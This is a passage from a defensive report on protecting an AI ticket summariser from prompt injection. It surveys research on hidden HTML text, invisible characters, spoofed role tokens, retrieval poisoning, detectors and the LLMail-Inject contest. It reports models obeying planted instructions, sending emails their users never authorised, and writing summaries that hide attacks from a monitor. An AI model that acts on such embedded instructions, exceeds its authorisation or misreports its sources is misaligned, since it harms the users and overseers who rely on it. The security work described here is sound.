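These were conflicts over formatting between a developer and a legitimate user, so they don't measure how often models would follow instructions in a stranger's ticket. They also don't show why models followed the user message over the system message, since the two differ in position and role, and usually in wording. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these separately in 14 open models and scored almost 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. When the lines were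 in separate messages, they followed the first one 23% to 63% of the time.

Laddha and colleagues also tested the same operator policy in two places, the real system message and labelled text in a user message, always ahead of the conflicting line. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model they tried followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all settings. No more than 3% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged over it. So in these models the role tag is one influence among several, and sometimes a weak one. Qwen 3 models tended to follow the later message, while gpt-oss models mostly followed the developer's message, so a prompt layout that works on one model may fail on its replacement.

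### Why tickets are a hard case

An honest ticket is full of instructions. Suppose that the hypothetical company receives this one:

> Exporting invoices to PDF has failed since Tuesday's update. To reproduce it, log in as an administrator, open any invoice and click Export. Ignore the first warning, which also appears when the export works. Then delete the temporary files and try again. This is from the log: "Session expired. Restart the service and contact your administrator." Please treat this as urgent and email me when it's fixed, because our auditors arrive on Friday.

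The ticket contains ten commands, and the reporter meant none of them for the summariser. Six tell an engineer how to reproduce the fault, two are log messages from a program to whoever was using it, and two are requests to the support staff. A good summariser would mention several of these commands without carrying any out. The company can't solve the problem by deleting every sentence that sounds like a command, because the engineer needs the reproduction steps.

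Bug reports can be even more confusing for a model. A customer reporting a fault in a chatbot may paste in a whole conversation, including the speaker labels. Someone reporting a fault in an automated workflow may attach the workflow's instructions. Each prompt at the hypothetical company also contains ten old tickets, which have their own commands.

Models can act on requests in such material even when nobody is attacking them. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an email assistant running on Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. It was told to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email, about a team-building event, asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation. The invented ticket's request to "email me when it's fixed" could cause the same mistake if the summariser could send email.

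The request for urgent treatment is different because the company also uses the model to suggest a priority, and an audit on Friday is a good reason to handle the ticket quickly. The model should therefore consider the request, but it shouldn't obey every reporter who asks for priority. The right response depends on how much weight the request deserves, which the separation score doesn't cover because it measures whether a model carries out a request or treats it as material.

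### Whether a complete fix is possible

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases its argument on requests such as an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command to the model. An assistant that handles refunds should act on the approval if it is genuine, but the same sentence is an attack if the approval is false. A defence that stopped outside text from influencing any action would also block genuine approvals.

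They analyse such cases with contextual integrity, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. An attacker can lie about any of these. Even an agent that gets all five right must decide whether the action is justified, and an attacker can influence that decision too, for instance by inventing an urgent need.

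The mathematical part of the argument is short. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced the same appearance and the action is wrong. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability p in both. Then:

chance of acting in the attack + chance of refusing the genuine request = p + (1 − p) = 1

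At least one of the two error rates must therefore be 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances will always be wrong in one of the two situations.

Some choices of p are still better than others. Suppose 1,000 reporters tell the hypothetical company that their whole office is unable to work, and five of them are lying. If the model marks all 1,000 tickets as urgent, it makes five mistakes, most of them minor, whereas if it marks none, it makes 995. Believing people is therefore a sensible policy for setting priorities, but it would be a poor one for changing the email address on an account, where a single mistake could give an attacker control of the account.

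The theorem applies to people as much as to models, since a support agent with the same information would face the same choice. It holds only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that it doesn't prove that every system has one, and that further checks can remove the ambiguity. If the company's monitoring shows whether the customer's office is online, the model no longer has to rely on the ticket. They also say that defences are not futile. The "always" in their title therefore depends on a separate, informal claim that attackers can keep inventing circumstances that no available check covers.

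In their experiments, a model playing the attacker wrote emails intended to get an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message its user had not authorised. Static test emails succeeded in under 1% of cases, but when the attacker could revise its emails, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, and its first email was enough in 61.4%. The same emails, unchanged, worked against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases. The conditions favoured the attacker, which could see the assistant's instructions and had up to 45 tries per scenario. Those instructions also told the assistant to send messages without asking whenever it judged that appropriate. A summariser that can't send anything is a much harder target for this attack, though a false claim could still get into its summary.

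Another of their experiments, which involved no attacker, used 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for an authorised internal task and also for a message to an outsider that nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Clear limits can therefore prevent many mistakes, at least when nobody is trying to get around them.

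People who expect models to get better at separating instructions from data can also cite recent test scores. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), produced for the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations. One of its simulated settings has the planted instruction in a support ticket's description. On average, the models resisted instructions in tool output 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GPT-5.4 scored 97.2%, while Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%. The best results are far above those that Geng and colleagues found in 2024 models, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

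On average, the models resisted 94.0% of attempts to make them close other people's tickets and 86.8% of attempts to extract the details of another ticket, but only 45.4% of attempts to make them misreport what the source said. Misreporting is the main danger for a summariser without tools, so a model's overall score on such a test may overstate how well it resists injection when summarising.

McCauley and colleagues generated their attacks from fixed templates, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks. Ye and colleagues suspect that models with high scores have mostly memorised familiar attacks. In earlier studies they cite, people and adaptive programs succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with nearly perfect benchmark results. They think lasting protection would require a model that represents the true source of text whatever its style, but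 they leave open how to build one. Some researchers are trying to do this by changing the model's architecture. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives instructions and data different internal representations from the start.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It argues that solving the open research problem of separating instructions from data could prevent a large class of attacks but is unlikely to be enough, because false data can still mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions. This seems right, and it means that the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Better models may learn to ignore commands in tickets, and the recent scores are a reason to expect progress, but better separation would not help a model check whether the reporter's office is really offline.

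A summariser can often avoid deciding whether an outage is real by writing that the customer reports one, which is accurate either way. The same model can't do this when it sets a priority, because the queueing software needs a single value.

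## Cleaning and screening incoming tickets

A company can remove some hostile text before the summariser reads it, in four steps: reduce the ticket to the text a person would see, take out reserved tokens, extract only the fields the summary needs, and run a detector on the rest. The first two steps take little effort and remove the text that staff are least likely to notice. Field extraction and the detector have to handle instructions written in plain sight.

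### The text a person would see

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a test by the security company Forcepoint on an email summariser that used Claude Haiku 4.5. The recipient of an email about an invoice saw 537 characters, but the model received 1,009, including 472 characters of planted text. In all ten runs, the summary gave a false date and a false amount, more than five times the real one, and left out a name and a deadline that the recipient could see. No summary mentioned a discrepancy. Forcepoint deliberately built the summariser without safeguards. It also set the randomness of the model's output to zero, so the ten runs are closer to one repeated result than to ten separate trials.

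Gibney recommends giving the model only the text that the reader sees. Deleting the HTML tags and keeping the words between them can make an injection more likely to succeed. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, had 13 models summarise web pages containing 100 real planted instructions, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received text without tags, and in 1.1% when they received the full HTML. A fifth of the HTML runs failed because the page was too long for the model, but that is too few to explain the difference. Deleting the tags removes clues that a passage is hidden but keeps the passage itself. The models also followed the instruction in 1.1% of runs when they received a snapshot made from the page as a browser displays it, and far fewer of those runs failed.

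A cleaning program has to work out what a browser would show, because looking only for the standard settings that hide an element misses many injections. Of the 2,939 injections in ordinary page elements that Khodayari and colleagues could still check, 2,703 were invisible to readers, but only 281 used those settings. Low contrast between text and background was much more common (2,397 cases), as was another element covering the text (1,860), and many injections combined several methods. The researchers found these by loading each page in a browser and checking the size, colour and position of the text. Tickets that arrive as HTML email can hide text in many of the same ways.

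Some characters are invisible or look like other characters. Normalisation converts variant forms of a character to a standard one, but it leaves many characters that take up no space, so the cleaning program must also strip those. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested normalisation and stripping together, separately from HTML cleaning, on 6,200 pages written in the style of social media. The table gives the share of queries in which the model followed the planted instruction.

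| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | HTML cleaning only | Normalisation and stripping only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |

HTML cleaning and normalisation each work on different hiding places and do almost nothing elsewhere, so a pipeline needs both. HTML cleaning still left attack success rates of about 10% in the places it was meant for. Guo and Wei used a standard cleaning library, which can leave in text that a browser would not display. When they used both methods and also made the model cite a passage for every sentence, the average attack success rate fell from 24.9% to 4.7%. HTML cleaning added only 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of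 about one second, and normalisation added five.

Of the attacks that still worked, 49% were plainly visible commands in the body text. Another 31% used invisible or look-alike characters inside blocks of code, where normalisation can miss them. This matters for bug reports because a builder may want to exempt code from cleaning so that engineers get it exactly as the reporter sent it. It is better to give the model a cleaned copy and let staff open the original, which still contains any unusual character that may have caused the bug. Attachments need the same care, since a PDF can contain text that doesn't appear on the page.

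The text that the cleaner removes is worth recording, because a large difference between a ticket's full text and its displayed text is a warning sign in itself. Some legitimate emails also contain hidden text, such as the preview line that marketing software adds.

### Reserved tokens

If a ticket contains a role tag typed as text and the software converts it into the real special token, the model receives what looks like a new user or system message. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top teams in a contest to attack an email assistant often used such tokens. The organisers removed these tokens from incoming emails for the second phase.

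Role tags in ticket text are mainly a concern for companies that run their own model, because an online provider's software normally writes the role tags. Removal should come after normalisation, which can turn look-alike characters into a working tag. Replacing each tag with a few plain words is better than deleting it, because deletion can join the text on either side into a new tag, and a customer reporting a chatbot fault may have included the tag for good reason.

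Even with the tokens removed, a ticket can imitate a user's request in ordinary words, and this can still cause the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found.

### Extracting only the necessary fields

An injected instruction can't steer the summariser if screening removes it first. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. Before the agent reads the result of a tool call, a model generates a description of the expected data, including its format and plausible values. A model then extracts only the data that fits. For example, if the expected data is an email address, few injected commands would match the format.

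For tasks that need a long piece of free text, such as an email to summarise, Yu and colleagues added a second step that shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software either rejects the text or has a model remove the part that triggered the call.

Both steps were tested on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The strongest of three fixed attacks succeeded against gpt-oss-120b in 26.5% of cases without a defence, 4.5% with extraction and 0.5% with both steps. The defences also considerably reduced the share of tasks the models completed when there was no attack. For gpt-oss-120b, that share fell from 61.9% to 54.6% with extraction and 48.5% with both steps. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 83.5% to 63.9% with extraction and 45.4% with both.

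The second step would do little for a summariser without tools, because an instruction to change the wording of a summary doesn't trigger a tool call. Extraction is more useful, but only for part of the ticket. In the invented ticket about invoices, the product, start date, error message and Friday audit all fit into fields, but the steps for reproducing the fault don't. The hypothetical company could therefore give the model that suggests priorities only a few fields, such as the type of fault, the number of people affected and any deadline, and keep the free text for the summary. Ordinary code should check the values against lists and ranges, because the extraction model reads the whole ticket and could follow an instruction in it.

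A false value in a valid format will pass every such check. Yu and colleagues give the example of a payment that goes to an attacker because a planted sentence supplied the wrong email address.

### How detectors work

The simplest detector searches for phrases that often appear in attacks. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 such phrases. This search and two smaller sources produced 31,206 matches, of which they confirmed 15,387 as injections. Many of the others came from tutorials, source code, documentation or news articles about prompt injection. A help desk for security or AI software would also receive many tickets that discuss prompt injection. The number of injections the search missed is unknown, because nobody has a list of those that used other words.

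A phrase list can be extended to catch paraphrases. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers had a model paraphrase each sentence from earlier successful attacks and measured how far the paraphrases strayed in meaning from the original. They then blocked any new sentence within that distance of the original. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only paraphrases produced in the same way, so it doesn't apply to a person trying to get around the list.

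Trained text classifiers are small models that learn from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. They score each new text and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold set by the builder. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Zhong, Miao and colleagues argue in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) that these classifiers rely too heavily on patterns from known attacks, such as the word "ignore", and so miss new attacks and flag harmless text that shares those patterns.

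*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) compared several detectors on 659 synthetic English examples. A separate test used 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one document and an attack in another. A detector passed only if it judged both correctly.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
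| Phrase list | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Rai's own model | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Prompt-Guard had good recall, but it flagged more than two thirds of the harmless texts, mostly because ordinary how-to writing contains commands, as tickets also do. Rai's model had an advantage in the test because its training examples came from the same generator. It also takes the user's request as input along with the document, which helps it detect commands that don't belong there. This would probably help less in a ticket summariser, where the request is nearly always the same. Rai didn't test adaptive attacks.

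Yu and colleagues also found that false positives can keep a model from completing legitimate tasks. When they used ProtectAI's classifier to reject suspicious tool results, the share of tasks that Qwen3-32B completed when there was no attack fell from 83.5% to 37.1%.

Another option is to use a second general-purpose model as a judge. In LLMail-Inject, the judge was told that business emails naturally contain requests to people, and that it should look for text meant to change what the email assistant does. Checking who a command is addressed to works well for tickets, because the commands in an honest ticket aren't meant for the summariser. But the judge has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can try to steer it too. The surrounding software should therefore give the judge no tools and accept only one of two labels from it. Using a judge also adds a model call for every ticket.

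Other detectors use a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally. TaskTracker records them before and after the model reads the outside text, and a linear probe is used to detect from the difference whether the model's task has changed. This model doesn't have to be the one writing the summary, so a company whose summariser runs on a commercial service can also use TaskTracker. In the contest, TaskTracker used small open models to protect an assistant running on GPT-4o-mini.

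Rennervate, a system by Zhong and colleagues, detects injected instructions using a model's attention scores, which determine how much each token of the model's answer draws on each earlier token. It learns to recognise the scores that occur when a model is following an injected instruction. It rates each token of the outside text, averages the ratings of neighbouring tokens and flags the text if it finds a long enough run of suspicious ones. It can then delete that run and keep the rest. The method needs access to the model's attention scores, which it can measure only after the model starts answering.

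*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) objects that most detectors flag anything resembling an instruction, even if the model would have ignored it. The paper's system, IntentGuard, makes a reasoning model list the instructions it intends to follow before it answers. Software then compares each listed instruction with the prompt to find where it came from. If the source is untrusted, the software either asks the user or masks the passage and runs the model again.

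IntentGuard raised no false alarms on ordinary AgentDojo tasks. When an attacking model revised its injections against each defence, they succeeded 72.3% of the time against an unprotected Qwen3-32B, 65.9% against a separate judge running on the same model, and 9.2% against IntentGuard. IntentGuard's weakness is that a model can follow an instruction without listing it. Under this attack, 10.9% of all the instructions Kang and colleagues checked were followed but not listed, and 19.3% were both listed and followed. More than a third of the instructions the model followed were therefore missing from its list, although some of these may have been the user's own. The method also has to insert text into the model's reasoning, which is easiest with a model the company runs itself.

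### The LLMail-Inject contest

Most tests of detectors use attacks that the researchers wrote themselves. LLMail-Inject, a competition organised by Microsoft researchers, offered prizes to anyone who could beat the defences of an assistant that summarised email and answered questions about it. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 distinct attack texts.

For each attempt, a participant wrote the subject and body of one email, which went into a simulated mailbox. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email that its user hadn't requested, with the address and content the organisers had specified. Participants couldn't see the assistant's answer, but they learned which stages each attempt had passed. They also knew which defence they were facing and broadly how it worked, but not the assistant's exact instructions. The contest had four levels:

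| Level | The user's request | Emails in the prompt | The attacker's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the latest emails | 2 | Always included, in last place |
| 2 | Summarise the latest emails | 10 | Always included, in the middle |
| 3 | Answer a question about a project | 10, chosen by a search | Included only if the search found it |
| 4 | Answer a question about a budget | 10, chosen by a search | As in level 3, but the attack also had to copy a profit forecast from another email |

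Each level had five defences: spotlighting, Microsoft's Prompt Shield (a trained text classifier), TaskTracker, a judge, and all four together. Participants could attack each pairing of level and defence on two models, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3-medium, which made 40 challenges.

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and received 370,724 attempts. About 9,000 failed immediately because the search didn't pick the email. The table shows what happened to the rest, in rounded figures. The organisers let the assistant answer even when a detector had flagged the email, so they could see what would have happened without the detector.

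| Stage reached | Attempts not flagged | Attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Email entered the prompt | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant tried to send an email | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 attempts at the bottom of the first column succeeded, 0.8% of the total. The assistant tried to send an email in 19% of flagged cases, compared with 4% of unflagged ones, so participants who disguised an attack well enough to avoid detection usually also weakened it. Detectors stopped 88% of the 24,400 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Their true rate is higher, because the unflagged column includes attempts against spotlighting alone, where no detector was running.

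The share of teams that eventually succeeded is more informative than a per-attempt success rate below 1%, because many attempts were early drafts or probes of the defences. Abdelnabi and colleagues report this share for level 4 with GPT-4o-mini. They also measured recall by rerunning the detectors on every attack text that had got the assistant to try to send an email. The ranges cover different versions of a detector.

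| Defence | Recall on phase 1 attacks | Recall on phase 2 attacks | Teams that beat it at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4–67.8% | 42.5–48.7% | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | Not a detector | Not a detector | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 76.1–94.9% | 89.6–99.8% | 44.0% |
| Judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 31.8% |
| All combined | 99.8% (detectors only) | Not reported | 16.6% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the attacks, yet nearly a third of the teams that tried to beat it at level 4 succeeded, because they could keep trying. Teams that beat the judge had failed an average of 506 times first, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 89 for the classifier, though the numbers varied widely between teams. Someone attacking a help desk would get much less feedback than these teams did, and 500 strange tickets from one reporter should attract attention. A detector with high recall therefore protects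 much better when the company also limits how many tickets one account can send and notices when several are flagged.

For the second phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened nearly all the defences. They updated the classifier and TaskTracker, rewrote the judge's instructions using attacks it had missed, added warnings and delimiters to the prompt, removed special tokens and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. They kept only the first two levels. Nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini, although at least three teams beat it on Phi-3. Because the organisers made all the changes at once, the result doesn't show which ones mattered. The text classifiers' recall fell below 50% on the new attacks.

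Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the success rates are a poor guide to how a current summariser would behave. Newer models still followed some of the same attacks, however, when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them. The ranking of the defences should last longer, since a text classifier receives the same words whichever model comes after it. The contest counted only unauthorised emails, so it provides no evidence on how well these detectors catch an attempt to soften a summary. Rai's results on a related problem are discouraging, because the detector flagged only two of 300 passages that contained invented facts but no instructions.

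### Counting the false alarms

The hypothetical company receives 60,000 tickets a month, six of them hostile. Suppose that it uses the better text classifier, with a recall of 67.8%, and that the false positive rate is 1%:

hostile tickets caught = 6 × 0.678 ≈ 4.1

false alarms = 59,994 × 0.01 ≈ 600

The classifier flags about 604 tickets a month, and roughly one in 150 of these contains an attack. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each would need 20 hours a month to find about four attacks, and would probably stop reading carefully early on.

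The 1% was an assumption. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured false positives on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, which are longer and messier than the emails they had used to set up the detectors. The judge flagged 5.0% of the Enron emails and the classifier flagged none. The classifier's true rate could plausibly still be as high as 0.3%, because a detector with that rate would flag nothing in about 5% of such samples (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The company should therefore allow for up to 180 false alarms a month from the classifier.

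| Detector and false positive rate | Hostile tickets caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 1% (assumed) | 4.1 | 600 | 1 in 150 |
| Judge, 1% (assumed) | 6.0 | 600 | 1 in 100 |
| Judge, 5% (measured on Enron emails) | 6.0 | 3,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All detectors, 10% (measured on Enron emails) | 6.0 | 6,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Switching from the classifier to the judge at its measured rate catches about two more hostile tickets a month and adds at least 2,400 false alarms. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends mostly on how the company handles flagged tickets.

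Tickets may produce more false alarms than Enron's emails because they contain more commands, logs and code. The company can find out by running the detector on a few thousand of its own old tickets, nearly all of which will contain no injection. It should also decide whether to check whole tickets or individual messages. If the detector checks each message separately and tickets average 4.5 messages, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 2,700 false alarms a month. Storing the result with the ticket avoids repeating the check each of the 600,000 times a month that the company inserts an old ticket into a prompt.

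### What to do with a flagged ticket

The easiest response to a flagged ticket is to withhold the summary. Staff then read the ticket themselves, as they did before the summariser was introduced. With the judge at a 5% false positive rate, one ticket in 20 arrives without a summary, and nobody has to investigate 3,000 alarms. A false alarm takes a few minutes of reading and doesn't affect the customer. The page should show why the summary is missing and any text that the cleaning step removed, as plain text with links and images turned off. Staff also need to know not to paste the ticket into another AI assistant.

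The company shouldn't reject a flagged ticket or move it down the queue. Almost all flagged tickets come from honest customers, and an intruder could otherwise delay a victim's report by adding a comment that triggers the detector. Staff or fixed rules should set the ticket's priority, because the model's suggestion is no longer reliable. The ticket should also stay out of the searchable archive until someone has cleared it, or its text could enter the prompts for other customers' tickets.

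A security specialist needs to see only the cases with stronger evidence, such as hidden text addressed to a model, reserved tokens in a ticket that isn't about AI software, or several flags from one account. The classifier can help here despite its poor recall, because it flagged few enough of the Enron emails that a person could look at each one.

Rennervate and IntentGuard can delete the suspicious passage and leave the rest of the ticket to be summarised, which keeps the summariser working during an attack. But a false alarm might remove the steps for reproducing a bug, and someone reading a fluent summary would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. If the company uses this method, the software should add a fixed notice that part of the ticket was removed, instead of relying on the model to mention it.

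## Adding past tickets and documents through retrieval

Retrieval can extend a hostile ticket's effect from its own summary to summaries of other customers' tickets, for as long as it stays in the archive. Suppose the hypothetical company's search picks one hostile ticket for 0.5% of its 60,000 monthly summaries. The ticket then enters 300 prompts a month, or 7,200 over two years if nobody notices it. At an attack success rate of 25%, it would alter 75 summaries a month.

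Few tickets come up that often. The archive holds 1.44 million old tickets, and the company inserts one 600,000 times a month, so the average ticket appears about 0.4 times a month. To appear 300 times, a ticket has to describe a very common problem, or its author has to write it so that searches find it.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that natural queries never retrieved ordinary injected text but almost always retrieved text designed to be found, and that the defences tested didn't prevent this. In *Architecture Matters*, however, Korn (2026) found that a plainly written false passage on the topic of a question reached the top ten results for about 61.5% of questions, and a crafted one for nearly all of them. The results for ordinary text probably differ because Korn's passage was on topic and answered the question. A hostile ticket that also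 describes a real fault would be closer to Korn's case.

### False facts that contain no instruction

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, distinguish planted instructions from planted text that serves as misleading evidence. An instruction tries to change the model's task, while a false fact changes only the information the model works from. For example, a planted ticket might falsely state that invoice exports work again once the customer turns off two-factor login, and that support has confirmed this. A detector that looks for instructions would miss this ticket because it contains none. Planted text can also mislead without being false, and *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) studies accurate documents that tell only one side.

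The best-known attack of this kind, PoisonedRAG, planted five texts per question in collections of millions of documents and produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% to 97% of the time. Korn objects that influential tests of such attacks also retrieved only five documents, so the planted texts could fill the whole context. Korn planted one passage and retrieved ten, using 921 factual questions, 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and GPT-5-mini. Before the attack, the search had found a correct source for every question.

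The ordinary design, which puts all ten passages into one prompt, answered 92.0% of the questions correctly when nothing was planted. Adding the plain false passage changed 49.3% of the answers that would have been right. The crafted passage, which also cast doubt on sources that disagreed with it, changed 81.9%. Other designs did better, and one that worked through about 2,600 passages had a rate of 24.4%. The plain passage also reasonably represents honest mistakes, such as outdated fixes, and a large archive will contain many of them.

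An earlier test of whole retrieval pipelines found lower rates. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) put 119 questions to a system that used Llama 3 8B by default. One unoptimised planted document produced the false answer in 19.3% of cases and a mixture of true and false in another 18.5%. Documents optimised for retrieval had success rates mostly around 40%, and two unoptimised documents worked about as well as one optimised document.

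Changing the pipeline's settings barely helped. When De Stefano and colleagues combined the most promising settings, the system gave more correct answers, but false answers remained about as common. Adding honest documents helped more. Six planted documents succeeded about 60% of the time against one honest document and about 45% against four. A help-desk fault that hundreds of customers have reported should therefore be harder to misrepresent than one with a single earlier ticket.

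All these experiments used questions with one right answer, so they are an imperfect guide to summaries. Most of a ticket summary should come from the new ticket, so a false statement in an old one may never become relevant. But a summary can also mislead by leaving something out, which a test of short answers won't detect. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found summarisation much more vulnerable than classification in tests on security logs. The manipulated summaries omitted or played down an attack but rarely called the log harmless outright, so a monitor looking for that verdict would have missed nearly all of them. In *LongPIBench* (2026), injections into long emails also remained effective against summarisation whatever the document's layout. Success rates from question answering are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how many summaries will go wrong.

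### Deciding what the search may return

Old tickets are useful mainly for suggesting a cause or a fix, so a summary of what the reporter wrote doesn't need them. The hypothetical company could leave them out of the prompt and show staff links to similar tickets beside the summary. This would cut its prompts from 5,000 tokens to 1,000 and stop a hostile ticket from affecting other customers' summaries by this route.

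If the company does want the model to suggest fixes, it can restrict the sources. Guo and Wei recommend conservative source policies for systems that read public text. *SHIELDA* (2025) lists further measures for a contaminated store, including limits on who can write to it, a record of where each entry came from, and a way to restore an earlier clean version. A help desk can keep tickets out of the search index even though it can't stop strangers from writing them. If the company replaces the ten old tickets with five reviewed help articles of 400 tokens each, the prompt has 3,000 tokens and the share of ticket text falls from 88% to 13%.

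Staff resolution notes are a reasonable addition to the index, but staff paste customers' words into them, and some pipelines save the model's summaries in the ticket. Text that came from a reporter should stay marked as untrusted after an employee or a model has copied or reworded it. Otherwise, malicious instructions in a ticket could enter the index through the ticket's summary.

A company that needs full tickets can still narrow the search:

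- It can search only the same customer's tickets, as SolarWinds does. This keeps a hostile ticket away from other customers, but also hides the fixes that worked for them.
- It can index a ticket only after staff have closed it and confirmed the resolution.
- It can allow at most one old ticket per reporter in each prompt, because several planted documents work better than one.

Limiting the search to one customer also deals with a danger that the question-answering studies don't cover. An honest user writes the query in those studies, but the software in a ticket pipeline usually builds it from the new ticket, so a stranger influences which old tickets the search returns. Without that limit, a reporter could describe a problem in a way that brings other customers' private details into the prompt.

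Researchers have paid little attention to protecting the store. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker starts by planting content in the store, but only four of the defence papers are mainly about that stage. The case for source rules therefore rests less on measurements than on the reasoning that a document can't enter the prompt if the search can't return it.

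### Filtering the candidates

Software can also check the search results before they enter the prompt. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, took the 100 best matches for each query and gave each one a risk score:

risk = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

Here r is the document's relevance to the query, and a measures signs that someone wrote the document to manipulate the search, such as repeated key terms. The variable i estimates how likely the document is to contain an instruction. The products ar and ir let a and i count differently in highly relevant documents. Training sets b and the β weights, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The software skips every document that scores above a threshold and continues down the list until it has ten.

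Zhou and colleagues tested the filter on 5,183 scientific abstracts, with 300 queries and four kinds of planted page. Depending on the search method, a planted page reached the top ten results in 84.5% to 94.1% of cases without the filter and in 13.8% to 15.8% with it. The filter wrongly withheld 0.59% to 0.65% of the clean pages. A filter that looked only for instructions still let the planted page through in 41.7% of cases.

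If those rates carried over, the hostile ticket in the example would enter about 50 prompts a month instead of 300. The filter would also keep honest tickets out of about 3,600 of the 600,000 places in the company's prompts. This does little harm, because the next-best match takes the empty place and nobody has to review anything. A false alarm about a new ticket does more harm, because staff lose its summary. The company can therefore use a stricter threshold for old tickets than for new ones.

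The rates may well not carry over to tickets. Honest tickets contain more commands than scientific abstracts. Overlap with other documents counts as a sign of manipulation, but a single outage can produce hundreds of nearly identical tickets. The planted pages in the test also came from the same four types that the filter had trained on, and nobody adapted an attack to the filter. Even so, under one search method, half of the pages that injected a question about a text's sentiment got through.

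The study also doesn't show how many successful attacks the filter prevents, because Zhou and colleagues ran 104 cases on two small models and could not confirm any successful injections even without the filter.

### Keeping only relevant passages

A defence can also ignore the question of whether a passage is hostile and keep only what bears on the query. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, split the retrieved text into passages of at least 50 characters and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then look for the set of passages with the highest score:

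score = −½ log(1 − s²) − 0.4V

In this formula, s is the similarity between the query and the average of the set, and V measures how much the passages differ from that average. A set with s = 0.8 and V = 0.2 scores 0.43. If adding an injected passage on another topic lowers s to 0.7 and raises V to 0.4, the score falls to 0.18, so the passage stays out. Comparing every possible set would take too long, so the program gives each passage a weight, adjusts the weights in 20 steps and keeps the passages with the highest weights. The method needs no examples of attacks and no extra calls to the language model.

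Phan and colleagues tested the method on 694 questions, pairing each with a short text and then with a version of that text extended to about 4,000 words. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 70B. The rates for fixed attacks are averages across five attack types, and the adaptive attacker knew the method and all its settings.

| Text and attack | No defence | MINE |
|---|---|---|
| Short text, fixed attacks | 70.5% | 0.6% |
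| Long text, fixed attacks | 75.5% | 0.4% |
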